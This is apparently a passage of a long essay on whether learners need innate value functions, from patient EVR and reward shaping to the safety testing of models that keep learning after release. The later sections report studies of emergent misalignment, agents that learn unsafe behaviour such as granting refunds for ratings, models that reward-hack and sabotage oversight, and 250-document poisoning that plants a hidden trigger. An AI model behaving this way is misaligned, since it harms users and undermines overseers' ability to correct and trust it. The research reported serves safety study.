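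But the value function has to be fairly accurate before it can save the learner any time. Physical Intelligence trained its value network on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations before the robots began to practise, and VAPO's score fell from 60 to 11 when its value function wasn't trained beforehand. A learner in an unfamiliar job would have no such record of past attempts. Unless part of its value function were built in, it would have to make many of the mistakes that a value function is meant to prevent.

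## Could a value function be partly innate?

Sutskever suggested to Patel that emotions modulate people's value function "in some important way that's hardcoded by evolution". When Patel remarked that emotions are surprisingly useful for something so simple, Sutskever answered that complex things can be very useful, but simple ones work across a much wider range of situations. Most human emotions come from earlier mammals, and he thinks they still serve people well in a very different world because they're simple. He gave hunger as a possible counterexample, since it misleads people where food is abundant.

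His evidence was a case he had read about, in which a stroke or an accident had destroyed a man's emotional processing. The man still spoke well, solved small puzzles and did fine on tests, but he felt no sadness or anger. He needed hours to choose his socks, and he made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever didn't name the patient, but the story closely resembles a case that Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio published in 1985 about a man they called EVR. Damasio made the case famous in his 1994 book *Descartes' Error*, where he called the patient "Elliot".

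### What patient EVR lost

EVR's injury came from a brain tumour and the operation to remove it. *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man* (Loring and Meador, 2006) describes him as a successful accountant of 35 when his personality began to change. The operation left damage on both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, above the eyes. Before the operation, according to *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, he was a happily married father of two and a leader in his community. Afterwards he put his savings into a building partnership with a colleague their employer had fired, and lost everything. He then lost several jobs because he was late and disorganised, and two marriages ended.

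Small decisions took him a very long time. He studied brands and prices before buying minor items, and shaving and washing his hair could take a whole day. Eslinger and Damasio reported that he could spend hours considering where to have dinner, comparing menus and seating plans and driving to each restaurant to see how busy it was, and still not decide.

EVR's intellect survived the operation. Two years later, he had a verbal IQ of 120 and a memory score of 140, where the average is 100. He also gave sensible answers about other people's dilemmas. One dilemma involved a psychiatrist who refused to treat a man because hunger had once driven the man to cannibalism. EVR replied that a psychiatrist's duty was to treat the patient, whatever he had done. He still knew how people should behave, but he didn't apply this knowledge to his own life.

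Sutskever's summary is therefore right about the man's intelligence and his decisions, but it is less certain that such patients feel nothing. Damasio wrote that Elliot described his own misfortunes without showing sadness, but *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) found mixed evidence from other people with similar damage. In one study, patients reported a sharp drop in negative feelings. In another, they responded normally when researchers put them in different moods, and they generally had more negative feelings than other people. The damage also doesn't always make decisions worse. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making* reports an improvement, although 16 of its 17 patients had damage on only one side of the brain.

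### The somatic-marker hypothesis

In *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, Damasio (1996) proposed that EVR could no longer use emotions to narrow down his options. When an emotion follows a kind of situation, the ventromedial cortex records the link. When a similar situation comes up, the cortex reactivates the emotion, either by changing the state of the body or by making the brain respond as if the body had changed. This signal, the somatic marker, labels an option as good or bad before the person reasons about it, sometimes without the person noticing.

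Without markers, all options seem roughly equal, so the person has to compare them by logic alone, which is slow and can leave out past experience. This matches the evenings EVR spent comparing restaurants. In reinforcement learning terms, a marker works like a value estimate because it summarises earlier outcomes and is available before the next one.

Damasio's group at the University of Iowa tested the idea with a card game, the Iowa gambling task. Players draw 100 cards from four decks without knowing how the decks differ. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* lists the wins and losses card by card. For the first ten cards of each deck, they add up as follows:

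| Deck | Win on every card | Losses in ten cards | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players gradually move to decks C and D. They also sweat slightly more just before they draw from a bad deck, as measured by skin conductance. Patients with ventromedial damage keep drawing from the bad decks and don't show this response. In 1997 the Iowa group reported that healthy players began choosing the good decks before they could explain why, and concluded that unconscious markers were guiding them.

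### Maia and McClelland's critique

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the players knew more than they had told the researchers. The Iowa group had asked only general questions, such as what players knew about the game. Maia and McClelland repeated the experiment with 20 students and asked another 20 more precise questions. After the first 20 cards and every ten after that, the second group rated each deck, estimated its average result and named the deck they would choose if they had to stick with one.

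At every stage, most of the students could identify one of the two decks that had given them the best results so far. Nearly everyone who chose well could also give figures that justified the choice. Their answers were, if anything, better than their play. Conscious knowledge was therefore enough to explain good choices, although Maia and McClelland acknowledge that this doesn't prove the students relied on it.

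The sweating may instead reflect uncertainty about the next card. In the original game, the bad decks also have the largest swings between winning and losing. When other researchers gave the good decks the larger swings, players sweated more before drawing from the good decks and still preferred them.

Maia and McClelland also explain the patients' results differently, as difficulty reversing an early preference. Deck B pays $100 a card, with a loss of $1,250 near the end of the first ten cards. After eight cards, a player who keeps a running average would value deck B at $100 and deck D at $50. After ten, the averages are −$25 and +$25, so the player has to reverse the preference. Patients with ventromedial damage are bad at such reversals in much simpler games too, even when they can report that the rules have changed. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reordered the cards so that the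 bad decks no longer looked good at the start, the patients played about as well as healthy people.

In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) replied that Maia and McClelland had tested no patients and had not measured skin conductance. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* adds that critics seem to assume that markers must be unconscious or must replace reasoning. But the body's role in the theory raises another problem. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* notes that on Damasio's account, the bodily response comes after the brain has evaluated what is at stake. If so, the body can relay a judgement of value but can't be its source.

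Much of this dispute doesn't affect Sutskever's argument, because a value function can be conscious or unconscious and can work without a sweat response. The important question for him is whether the values that EVR could no longer use were innate.

### Was the lost value learned?

The gambling task can't show a loss of innate value, because players have to learn which decks are good. Damasio's hypothesis also concerns learning. He describes the ventromedial cortex as holding links between situations and emotions that a person has learned from experience. A startling noise or a flash of light triggers an unlearned reaction through a simpler network.

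Other tests also suggest that the patients keep basic reactions to good and bad events. *Different contributions of the human amygdala and ventromedial prefrontal cortex to decision-making* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1999) compared them with people who had damage to the amygdala, a brain structure important for emotion. Neither group sweated before a risky choice. But the ventromedial patients did sweat when they won or lost play money, and they learned to react to a picture that came before an unpleasantly loud sound, while the people with amygdala damage did neither.

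Schneider and Koenigs describe another experiment in which patients with ventromedial damage kept choosing a food after they had eaten their fill of it. Fullness is about as innate as a signal can be, and the damage apparently kept it from lowering the value of that food. These patients can also have inconsistent preferences, such as preferring X to Y and Y to Z but choosing Z over X.

Two people who suffered prefrontal damage as infants had worse problems than EVR. Loring and Meador report that one was 15 months old when a vehicle ran her over, and the other was three months old when surgeons removed a tumour. As adults, both stole, attacked people and neglected their own children. Unlike EVR, they couldn't say how people should behave in social situations, presumably because they had never learned. This suggests that the region is needed to acquire social values as well as to use them.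 But two cases can't show whether the region also contains innate values, and one of these people had damage only on the right side.

EVR's history therefore shows that a person without working value estimates can reason well and still make terrible decisions. It gives little support to the idea that those estimates are innate. However, Sutskever said only that emotions modulate the value function, which could be true if the emotions evolved and people learn from experience which situations to associate with them.

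### Innate reward and innate value

An innate reward makes an event good or bad in itself. *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* (Rolls, 2023) gives sweet taste and pain as examples that are defined by genes and don't have to be learned. An innate value would be an expectation about what comes next. An animal born with a low value for snakes would expect something bad to follow when it saw one. That expectation should fade if the animal met many harmless snakes, but a bite would still hurt even if it had been bitten many times before.

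Brain recordings support the idea that innate rewards train learned values. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague examined dopamine-releasing neurons in monkeys. At first these neurons fired when a monkey unexpectedly received fruit juice. After a light had signalled the juice many times, they fired in response to the light and no longer to the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, they stopped firing at the moment it was due.

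The temporal-difference error behaves this way. If the juice counts as a reward of 1 and there is no discounting, then before training the light has a value of 0 and the juice produces an error of +1. After training, the light raises the expected reward from 0 to 1, so the +1 error occurs when the light comes on. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 − 1 = 0, and when it doesn't, the error is 0 − 1 = −1. The monkeys liked juice without training, but they had to learn the value of the light.

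Fear of snakes seems to be partly innate and partly learned. Monkeys raised in a laboratory usually aren't afraid of snakes, so they don't inherit the fear fully formed. In 1989 Michael Cook and Susan Mineka showed such monkeys videos of another monkey reacting with terror, edited so that it seemed to be looking at a toy snake, a toy crocodile, artificial flowers or a toy rabbit. After 12 sessions, the monkeys that had seen the snake or the crocodile were afraid of it, while those that had seen the flowers or the rabbit were not.

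So the monkeys inherited a readiness to learn a particular value. One way to model this is with a learning rate that depends on the object. Suppose that both objects start at 0, that each frightening video has a value of −1, and that a monkey corrects half of its error when it sees a snake but only 2 per cent when it sees a flower. After three videos, it values the snake at −0.88 and the flower at −0.06. Genes could set these rates without encoding any values.

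### What a built-in first estimate changes

In theory, a designer can give a learner first estimates without changing what it should ultimately do. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved the main result in 1999. They studied shaping rewards, which are extra payments that guide a learner towards its goal. Let Φ(s) be any number assigned to state s. If the learner receives an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

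whenever it moves from s to s′, the best behaviour stays the same. They also showed that no other kind of extra payment has this guarantee in every environment.

Eric Wiewiora proved in 2003 that these payments are equivalent to starting the learner with different values. Compare a learner that starts with values U = 0 and receives the payments with another that starts with V = Φ and doesn't. The first learner's error after a step is

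r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γU(s′) − U(s) = r + γ[U(s′) + Φ(s′)] − [U(s) + Φ(s)]

If V = U + Φ, the right-hand side is the second learner's error, r + γV(s′) − V(s). V starts equal to U + Φ, and both learners then make the same corrections, so the two sides stay equal. Wiewiora's proof applies this reasoning to action values and shows that the two learners also behave identically if they choose actions by comparing those values.

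A corridor of five rooms shows the benefit. A learner starts in room 1 and moves to a neighbouring room at each step. Reaching the food in room 5 earns a reward of 1 and ends the trip. The discount factor, γ, is 0.9. The learner always moves to the neighbouring room with the higher value, chooses at random if they are equal, and corrects the whole error after each step. One learner starts with values of zero, while another has inherited a rough estimate that rises towards the food, as a smell might.

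| Room | True value | Inherited estimate | After one trip, starting from zero | After one trip, starting from the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The learner that starts from zero wanders at random and needs 16 moves on average to reach the food, while the learner with the inherited estimate walks straight there in four. Over the first four trips combined, the learner that starts from zero makes an average of 36 moves and the other makes 16. In a corridor of a hundred rooms, the first trip would take an average of 9,801 moves from zero and 99 with a similar estimate. The inherited estimate helps even though most of its numbers are wrong, and experience replaces them with the true values.

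The equivalent shaping rewards are 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.2 = +0.16 for moving from room 1 to room 2 and 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.22 for moving back, so pacing between the rooms produces no net gain. Over a complete trip from room 1, the discounted shaping rewards add up to −0.2 by every route, so the shortest route is still the best.

An innate reward has no such guarantee. Suppose room 3 smells pleasant and the learner receives 0.3 each time it enters. From room 2, going straight to the food is worth 0.3 + 0.9³ × 1 = 1.03, while walking back and forth between rooms 2 and 3 forever is worth 0.3/(1 − 0.9²) = 1.58, so the best behaviour is now never to eat. Ng and colleagues mention a real case of this kind, in which a simulated cyclist learned to ride in circles because researchers rewarded it for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away.

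Even a first estimate can cause lasting harm if it keeps the learner from gaining experience. If room 3 starts with a value of −1 and all the other rooms with 0, the learner goes from room 1 to room 2, turns around, and never discovers that room 3 is harmless. Ng's theorem still holds, since going on to the food is still the best behaviour, but the learner won't find it unless it sometimes tries moves it rates as worse. Phobias persist in much the same way, and therapists treat them by having patients approach what they fear.

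Wiewiora's result also assumes that the learner stores a separate number for each situation. In a neural network, correcting the value of one situation also changes the values of others, so useful first estimates may disappear before the learner can use them.

### Evolved rewards in simulations

In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman let simulated evolution design a value function, rather than writing a reward function by hand. Their simulated creatures lived on a grid with plants to eat and carnivores to avoid. Each creature inherited two neural networks. The first rated how good the present situation was and never changed during the creature's life. The second chose actions and learned from the ratings, becoming more likely to repeat an action if the rating rose afterward and less likely if it fell. Creatures whose inherited ratings led them to learn useless habits tended to die without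 offspring.

In Ackley and Littman's simulation, populations that combined evolution with learning did better than populations with only one of them. The creatures learned from the change in their inherited ratings from one step to the next, which has the same form as a shaping reward with γ = 1. They had no other reward to learn from, whereas in the corridor, food provides a separate reward that corrects a bad estimate. A creature that inherited a high rating for carnivores would have learned to approach them, and only natural selection could correct the mistake. The evolved evaluators therefore worked more like innate rewards than like innate first estimates.

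Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto asked in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009) which reward evolution should give a learner. In one of their simulations, fitness depended only on how long a creature went without being hungry, but the creature couldn't eat while thirsty. The researchers had creatures learn with many different reward functions and measured the fitness each produced. The best reward function differed from fitness itself because it also favoured not being thirsty, which had no direct effect on fitness. With unlimited time, a creature could have learned that water makes eating possible, but its life was too short to rely on learning alone.

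An innate reward can therefore be useful because it differs from the true goal. It carries the same risk as the pleasant smell in room 3, since a creature that enjoys water enough might never look for food. Starting the creature with an estimate that water is valuable would avoid that risk, but the estimate would have to cover all the situations in which water is useful, while a reward for drinking needs only a signal from the body.

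An outer search can also design the learning procedure and leave the values to experience. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a population of agents in many environments. A second network determined how the agents updated their policies and predictions, and the researchers adjusted this network so that the agents earned more reward. The resulting rule outperformed existing human-designed rules on a standard set of Atari games and did well on demanding benchmarks that the researchers had not used to develop it.

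The agents made predictions whose meaning nobody had specified in advance. Some of these predictions changed shortly before important events, such as a large reward, so they partly resembled a value function. The rule worked in unfamiliar games because it did not depend on any particular screen or object. It is closer to the inherited learning algorithms that Karpathy has in mind than to inherited emotions, and the agents still received each game's score as their reward.

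### Can genes refer to learned concepts?

Sutskever told Patel that it is easy to imagine how evolution made people want food that smells good, because a smell is a chemical and the genome can connect a sensor for it to the dopamine neurons. He finds the desire for social standing much harder to explain, because no sensor detects standing and recognising it takes a large part of the brain. He still feels strongly that this desire is built in, and thinks it evolved quickly.

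Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, bases an argument on this difficulty in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). A person learns concepts such as family and death, and the learning determines which neurons represent them. The genome is set before this learning happens, so it can't contain the concepts' locations. Researchers struggle to find particular concepts in a trained artificial network even when they can inspect every weight, and the genome would have to specify where concepts are in the brain without any such inspection. Turner concludes that genes probably specify only simple things, such as rewards based on sensory signals, and that people learn their more complex values from these.

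Sutskever had considered one way around the problem. Brain regions are in roughly the same place in most people, so evolution might have hard-coded a location and made people care about whatever was active there. He rejected the idea because some people lose half of their brain to surgery in childhood, and the usual regions all develop in the remaining half. Patel added that in people born blind, other senses take over the visual areas, but he doubted that this removes the desire for other people's approval.

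Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, describes a mechanism that doesn't need a location. In his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, and a steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes largely hard-wire the steering subsystem, which does its own crude sensory processing and triggers innate reactions. The learning subsystem contains what he calls thought assessors, which learn to predict those reactions from the person's thoughts.

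Suppose a child sees something slithering across a path. A hard-wired detector in the steering subsystem responds to the movement and triggers alarm. The child's thought assessor then adjusts its connections so that whatever was active in the cortex just beforehand, including the learned concept of a snake, predicts alarm. Later, the word "snake" or a rustle in the grass can trigger alarm on its own. The genes don't have to specify which neurons represent a snake, because learning connects the concept to the reaction.

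Turner and Byrnes agree that genes can't attach a value directly to a learned concept. They differ mainly in emphasis. Byrnes describes a supervisor that keeps correcting the learned values throughout life. Turner stresses that a person's values depend on their history of rewards and can come to concern things the original reward circuits never measured.

Cook and Mineka's results with monkeys partly fit Byrnes's account. The other monkey's terror could have triggered the innate reaction, which the observers then learned to associate with the toy snake. But if a snake detector could trigger fear by itself, the observers should have been afraid at first sight, and they weren't. Perhaps the detector only directs attention to the snake or speeds up learning about it. The desire for social standing is even harder to explain, since Byrnes's account needs a simple signal that reliably accompanies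 approval. He has called explaining human social instincts an open problem, so Sutskever's puzzle doesn't yet have an accepted solution.

Under either account, designers could hard-wire a few signals that a machine can measure and let it learn which situations produce them, but they shouldn't expect to write a value like "be a considerate colleague" directly into an untrained network.

### Can pre-training supply the first estimates?

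Designers of language models can add the value function after the network has learned its concepts, which evolution could not do. They can use the word "considerate" in a prompt instead of finding the neurons that represent it. Pre-training text also contains a great many human judgements, from book reviews to comments on a program's faults. Patel asked Sutskever whether something like a value function might therefore come from pre-training. Sutskever thought it could, but said this was "not 100% obvious".

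*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, gives some direct evidence. They trained models to estimate the probability of answering a question correctly before attempting it. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, this probability is the value of the question. The estimates were good on the kinds of questions used in training. On new kinds of tasks, they were still somewhat informative but often too high or too low. The models needed extra training on their own successes and failures to make these estimates, so pre-training alone did not provide the ability.

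OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 suggests that pre-training also helps a model judge its answers. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the base model was right about as often as its probabilities implied. For example, about 70 per cent of the answers to which it gave a 70 per cent probability were correct. Post-training made the probabilities considerably less accurate.

Developers already use finished models to judge other models' work. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-4's preferences between two answers with those of human experts. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85 per cent of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 81 per cent of the time. But the model judges had unintended biases. Some preferred an answer because it was longer, and reversing the order of two similar answers changed GPT-4's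 verdict in about a third of cases.

Judging finished answers is also easier than estimating the value of unfinished ones, which even GPT-5 struggled to do in Shan and colleagues' tests. So pre-training seems to provide the concepts a value function needs, but the estimates require training on how attempts turned out.

A language model's preferences can nevertheless guide a learner in a new environment. In *Motif* (2023), Martin Klissarov, Pierluca D'Oro and colleagues used a Llama 2 model to compare pairs of short messages from NetHack, a complex dungeon game, and choose the one that described the better event. They converted these preferences into a reward, and a separate agent trained only on that reward achieved a higher game score than one trained directly on the score. Llama 2's training data presumably included text about NetHack or similar games, so it could recognise progress that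 the score rewarded only much later.

Klissarov and colleagues used the model's opinions as a reward, so nothing in the training corrected them. Ng's theorem implies that a developer could instead use the same opinions as first estimates, which the game's own score would then correct. Suppose a judge preferred long reports. A learner that treated this preference as a reward would write longer and longer reports. If it treated the preference as a first estimate instead, it would initially expect long reports to do well, then lower that expectation when readers complained or stopped reading.

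That correction depends on a reliable reward from somewhere else. NetHack provides a score, but a new dispatcher at the haulage firm has only comments from customers and colleagues, which are sparse and sometimes unfair. A pre-trained model would start the job with reasonable opinions about politeness and punctuality, but not about which customers exaggerate their complaints. Kadavath's results suggest that its confidence would be least reliable in the unfamiliar parts of the work.

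## What changes for safety testing if deployed models keep learning?

A model that starts a job with unreliable judgement will probably learn some wrong lessons there, after its developer has finished testing it. Developers publish safety results in a system card, a report on one named release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), for example, names GPT-5.2 Thinking as the main baseline. The comparison makes sense because both models have fixed weights. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, considers fixed weights the basis of trust in current AI, since a system that worked yesterday should work today. A model that kept learning could behave differently for different users, which he thinks would cause problems with security and consistency.

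### What a test result still shows after an update

Suppose testers send a model 1,000 randomly chosen harmful requests and it refuses them all. They can then be 95 per cent confident that it would comply with fewer than 0.3 per cent of such requests, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. This limit applies only to the weights they tested. After a small update, the old result is still a reasonable guess, but testers can no longer be 95 per cent confident in the limit.

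Two networks can even give identical answers in every test and respond very differently to the same update. Take a network with two weights in sequence, so that its output is w₂ × w₁ × x. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both return the input unchanged, whatever it is. Now train each network once on an example in which the input 1 should give 2, with half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1:

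| Weights before (w₁, w₂) | Output for input 1 | Weights after one update | Output for input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | (1.1, 1.1) | 1.21 |
| (10, 0.1) | 1 | (10.01, 1.1) | 11.01 |

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model's answers to test questions, however many, can't guarantee that it will stay safe after even one update on harmless data. The researchers also built language models that passed standard tests of privacy, honesty and refusal of harmful requests, then failed badly after one such update. Because they designed the models to do this, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such models.

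A developer can avoid part of the problem by updating a copy of the model and testing it before release, as Cursor does with its coding agent. Cursor has one shared model to test, up to about five times a day. If 100 customers each had their own copy and every copy changed daily, the developer would have 36,500 versions to test a year, and most could get only a short automatic test.

### Narrow training with broad effects

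A short test that covers only the skill an update was supposed to improve could miss harmful changes in the model's other behavior. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the user hadn't asked for. The fine-tuned model then gave malicious answers to selected questions unrelated to programming about a fifth of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The broad effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer-security class, which suggests that the first fine-tuned model had learned something about malicious intent as well as how to write insecure code.

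*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the effect with wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and personal finance. After training on bad car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice, which is a concern for models that learn after deployment because a reviewer is more likely to miss subtle errors. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had the same effect.

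The results were milder with more realistic training. Data written by people caused broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the trained model had become slightly incoherent. Models that learned to cheat the grading of real coding tasks didn't become malicious in general, but they deceived and sabotaged oversight more often. Cursor's agent, which learned to make invalid tool calls to avoid penalties, is most similar to these models.

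The damage was also easy to repair when researchers knew about it. Training on 200 good examples fully removed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Wang and colleagues found a possible warning sign using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into components that people can often interpret. One component, which they called a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined, sometimes before the model's answers showed a problem.

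*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar components in four open-weight models. Strengthening one of them made aligned models misbehave in up to 62 per cent of answers, while adjusting such components returned misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for the source of these components and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

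Monitoring such components could take less work than repeating every test, but researchers found them by training models on deliberately bad data, and other kinds of drift may not involve them. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the harm varies from question to question, so a short test could miss it. They partly predicted scores on individual questions from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning, which might help testers choose questions.

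### Agents that get worse as they learn

In most of these experiments, researchers supplied the bad lessons. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that improve themselves through their own work, and called the harmful side effects "misevolution". The table gives the share of harmful coding requests that two agents refused:

| What the agent changed | Before | After | With a warning added to the prompt |
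|---|---|---|---|
| Its notes on how to fix software | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Its procedure for solving coding problems | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

Neither agent changed its weights. The first had only summarised strategies from three rounds of ordinary bug fixing. The share of harmful requests it successfully carried out rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent, so fewer than half of the requests it no longer refused led to harm in the test. The second had adopted the innocent-looking procedure of writing three answers and combining them into one. The combining step favoured detailed answers, which made the response to a harmful request more harmful.

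Changing the weights had a similar effect. Shao and colleagues tested models that had written their own programming exercises and trained on them. All had become less safe, although the exercises contained nothing explicitly harmful. Safety declined gradually over a run of 200 training steps. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its original level. A likely explanation is catastrophic forgetting, since the models had learned to refuse harmful requests earlier and got no practice at it from programming exercises. If so, replaying safety examples during the training should help.

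Misbehaviour can also appear suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds. It behaved well until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it concluded that refunds earn high ratings.

To test for this kind of mistake more widely, the researchers wrote 40 sets of past experiences in sales, service, medicine and finance and gave them to seven leading models as memories. In one case, a user had been shot, and an agent whose memories favoured reassurance suggested deep breathing. No model behaved unsafely without the memories, but with them the models did so in 71.8 per cent of cases on average, or 51.4 per cent when told to treat the memories only as a reference. The researchers designed the cases to elicit unsafe behaviour, so these rates don't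 predict how often real agents would fail.

### Users who teach bad behaviour

Some users will teach a model bad behaviour on purpose. In March 2016 Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within about a day of release because users had got it to post racist messages. Modern models are also vulnerable if users can influence their training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cites earlier findings that as few as ten hostile examples can weaken a model's safety training, and that even harmless instruction data can do so.

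One user could easily supply ten examples to a private copy, but the damage would be confined to that copy. In a shared model, millions of other interactions would dilute the examples, though this may protect the model less than it seems. Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 planted documents could give a model a hidden trigger. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion weights, although the larger model had trained on more than 20 times as much text. The trigger only made the models write gibberish, and more complex behaviour may be harder to plant.

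Inspecting the training data may not be enough either. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned model wrote sequences of numbers and another model trained on them. The second model could become misaligned too, even after the researchers removed every number with sinister associations. If this happened among copies of a deployed assistant, one misaligned copy could make the others misaligned through data that looked harmless.

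### Gradual release as a safeguard

Sutskever sees gradual release as part of the solution. He told Patel that he now puts more weight on deploying AI incrementally and in advance, because even most people who work on AI can't imagine how powerful future systems will be, and reading about such a system is no substitute for seeing it work. He predicts that as AI becomes visibly powerful, competing companies will cooperate on safety, and governments and the public will want to act. His company might still develop a superintelligence without selling weaker products first, but even then he would release it gradually.

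Patel argued for this approach by comparing it to aircraft and the Linux operating system. Aircraft became safer, and bugs in Linux harder to find, mostly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them. The comparison assumes that early failures are visible and small enough to survive, and that corrections last. A repaired fault in an aircraft usually stays repaired because the aircraft doesn't redesign itself between flights, but a learning system could pick up the same fault again, or a new one, from its next customer. People may also fail to notice the fault. In the refund example, the customer was pleased, and the high rating caused the problem.

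Still, freezing a model has its own risks. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) points out that rules and social norms change and that people discover new kinds of failure after release, so a model may need further training to stay acceptable. Sutskever also suggested that AI alignment is difficult partly because models generalise unreliably, including when they learn human values. If better learners also generalised better, they might keep their values more reliably as they learned, but he said nobody knows yet whether this is true.

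### Rules for systems that change

The European Union's AI Act directly addresses learning after release, but only for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 15 will require providers to reduce the risk that a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. For example, hiring software that rejects graduates of one college would never receive evidence that they do good work. The article also covers attempts to corrupt training data.

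Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. Changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. For instance, the hiring company could plan to retrain its software every month and specify how accurate it must remain.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan, which Congress authorised in December 2022. According to the FDA's guidance, a plan for AI software should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their risks and benefits. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A program that looks for strokes in brain scans could then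 learn from scans at additional hospitals, as long as it still passed a fixed test.

Both arrangements work best for a system with one purpose and a clear measure of success. They fit Sutskever's 15-year-old badly because its developer wouldn't know at release whether it would become a programmer or a doctor, and so couldn't list the changes in advance. The developer could still specify which tests each update must pass and when to restore an earlier version.

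The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which require providers of the most capable ones to evaluate and reduce serious risks. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a provider's later training as part of the same model's lifecycle, so these duties continue after release. However, the rules have no equivalent of Article 43's provision on planned changes.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, so customers who change a model are mostly exempt. For Llama 3 70B, that means training on about 5 trillion tokens. An office producing a million tokens a day would take nearly 14,000 years to write that many, but it could change the model's behaviour with far fewer.

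### A limit on pre-training loss

OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 would limit the base model that developers start with. Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not train a base model to a loss below the first limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's chain of thought. They would then agree on the next limit.

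He expects models with lower losses to be harder to audit and more aware of being tested or trained. According to Free Press Journal, he thinks that AI could bring a large number of advances in pre-training as soon as 2027, and that its help with safety research is unlikely to keep up.

PYMNTS notes that Pachocki's proposal sets no first limit and no date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the proposal also doesn't settle the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's tokenizer cuts text into more pieces than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. If it produced 20 per cent more tokens for the same text, an Anthropic model as good as an OpenAI model with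 a loss per token of 0.76 would have a loss per token of 0.63.

A limit on base-model loss wouldn't account for abilities that a model gains after pre-training. Pachocki admits this for chain-of-thought reasoning, and it is also true of learning on the job. A company could stop at the limit, release the model and let it learn for years without changing the base model's recorded loss. Measuring the updated model's loss on OpenAI's code wouldn't solve the problem, because an assistant that had learned to run a haulage firm would be no better at predicting that code, and might be worse if it had forgotten some programming.

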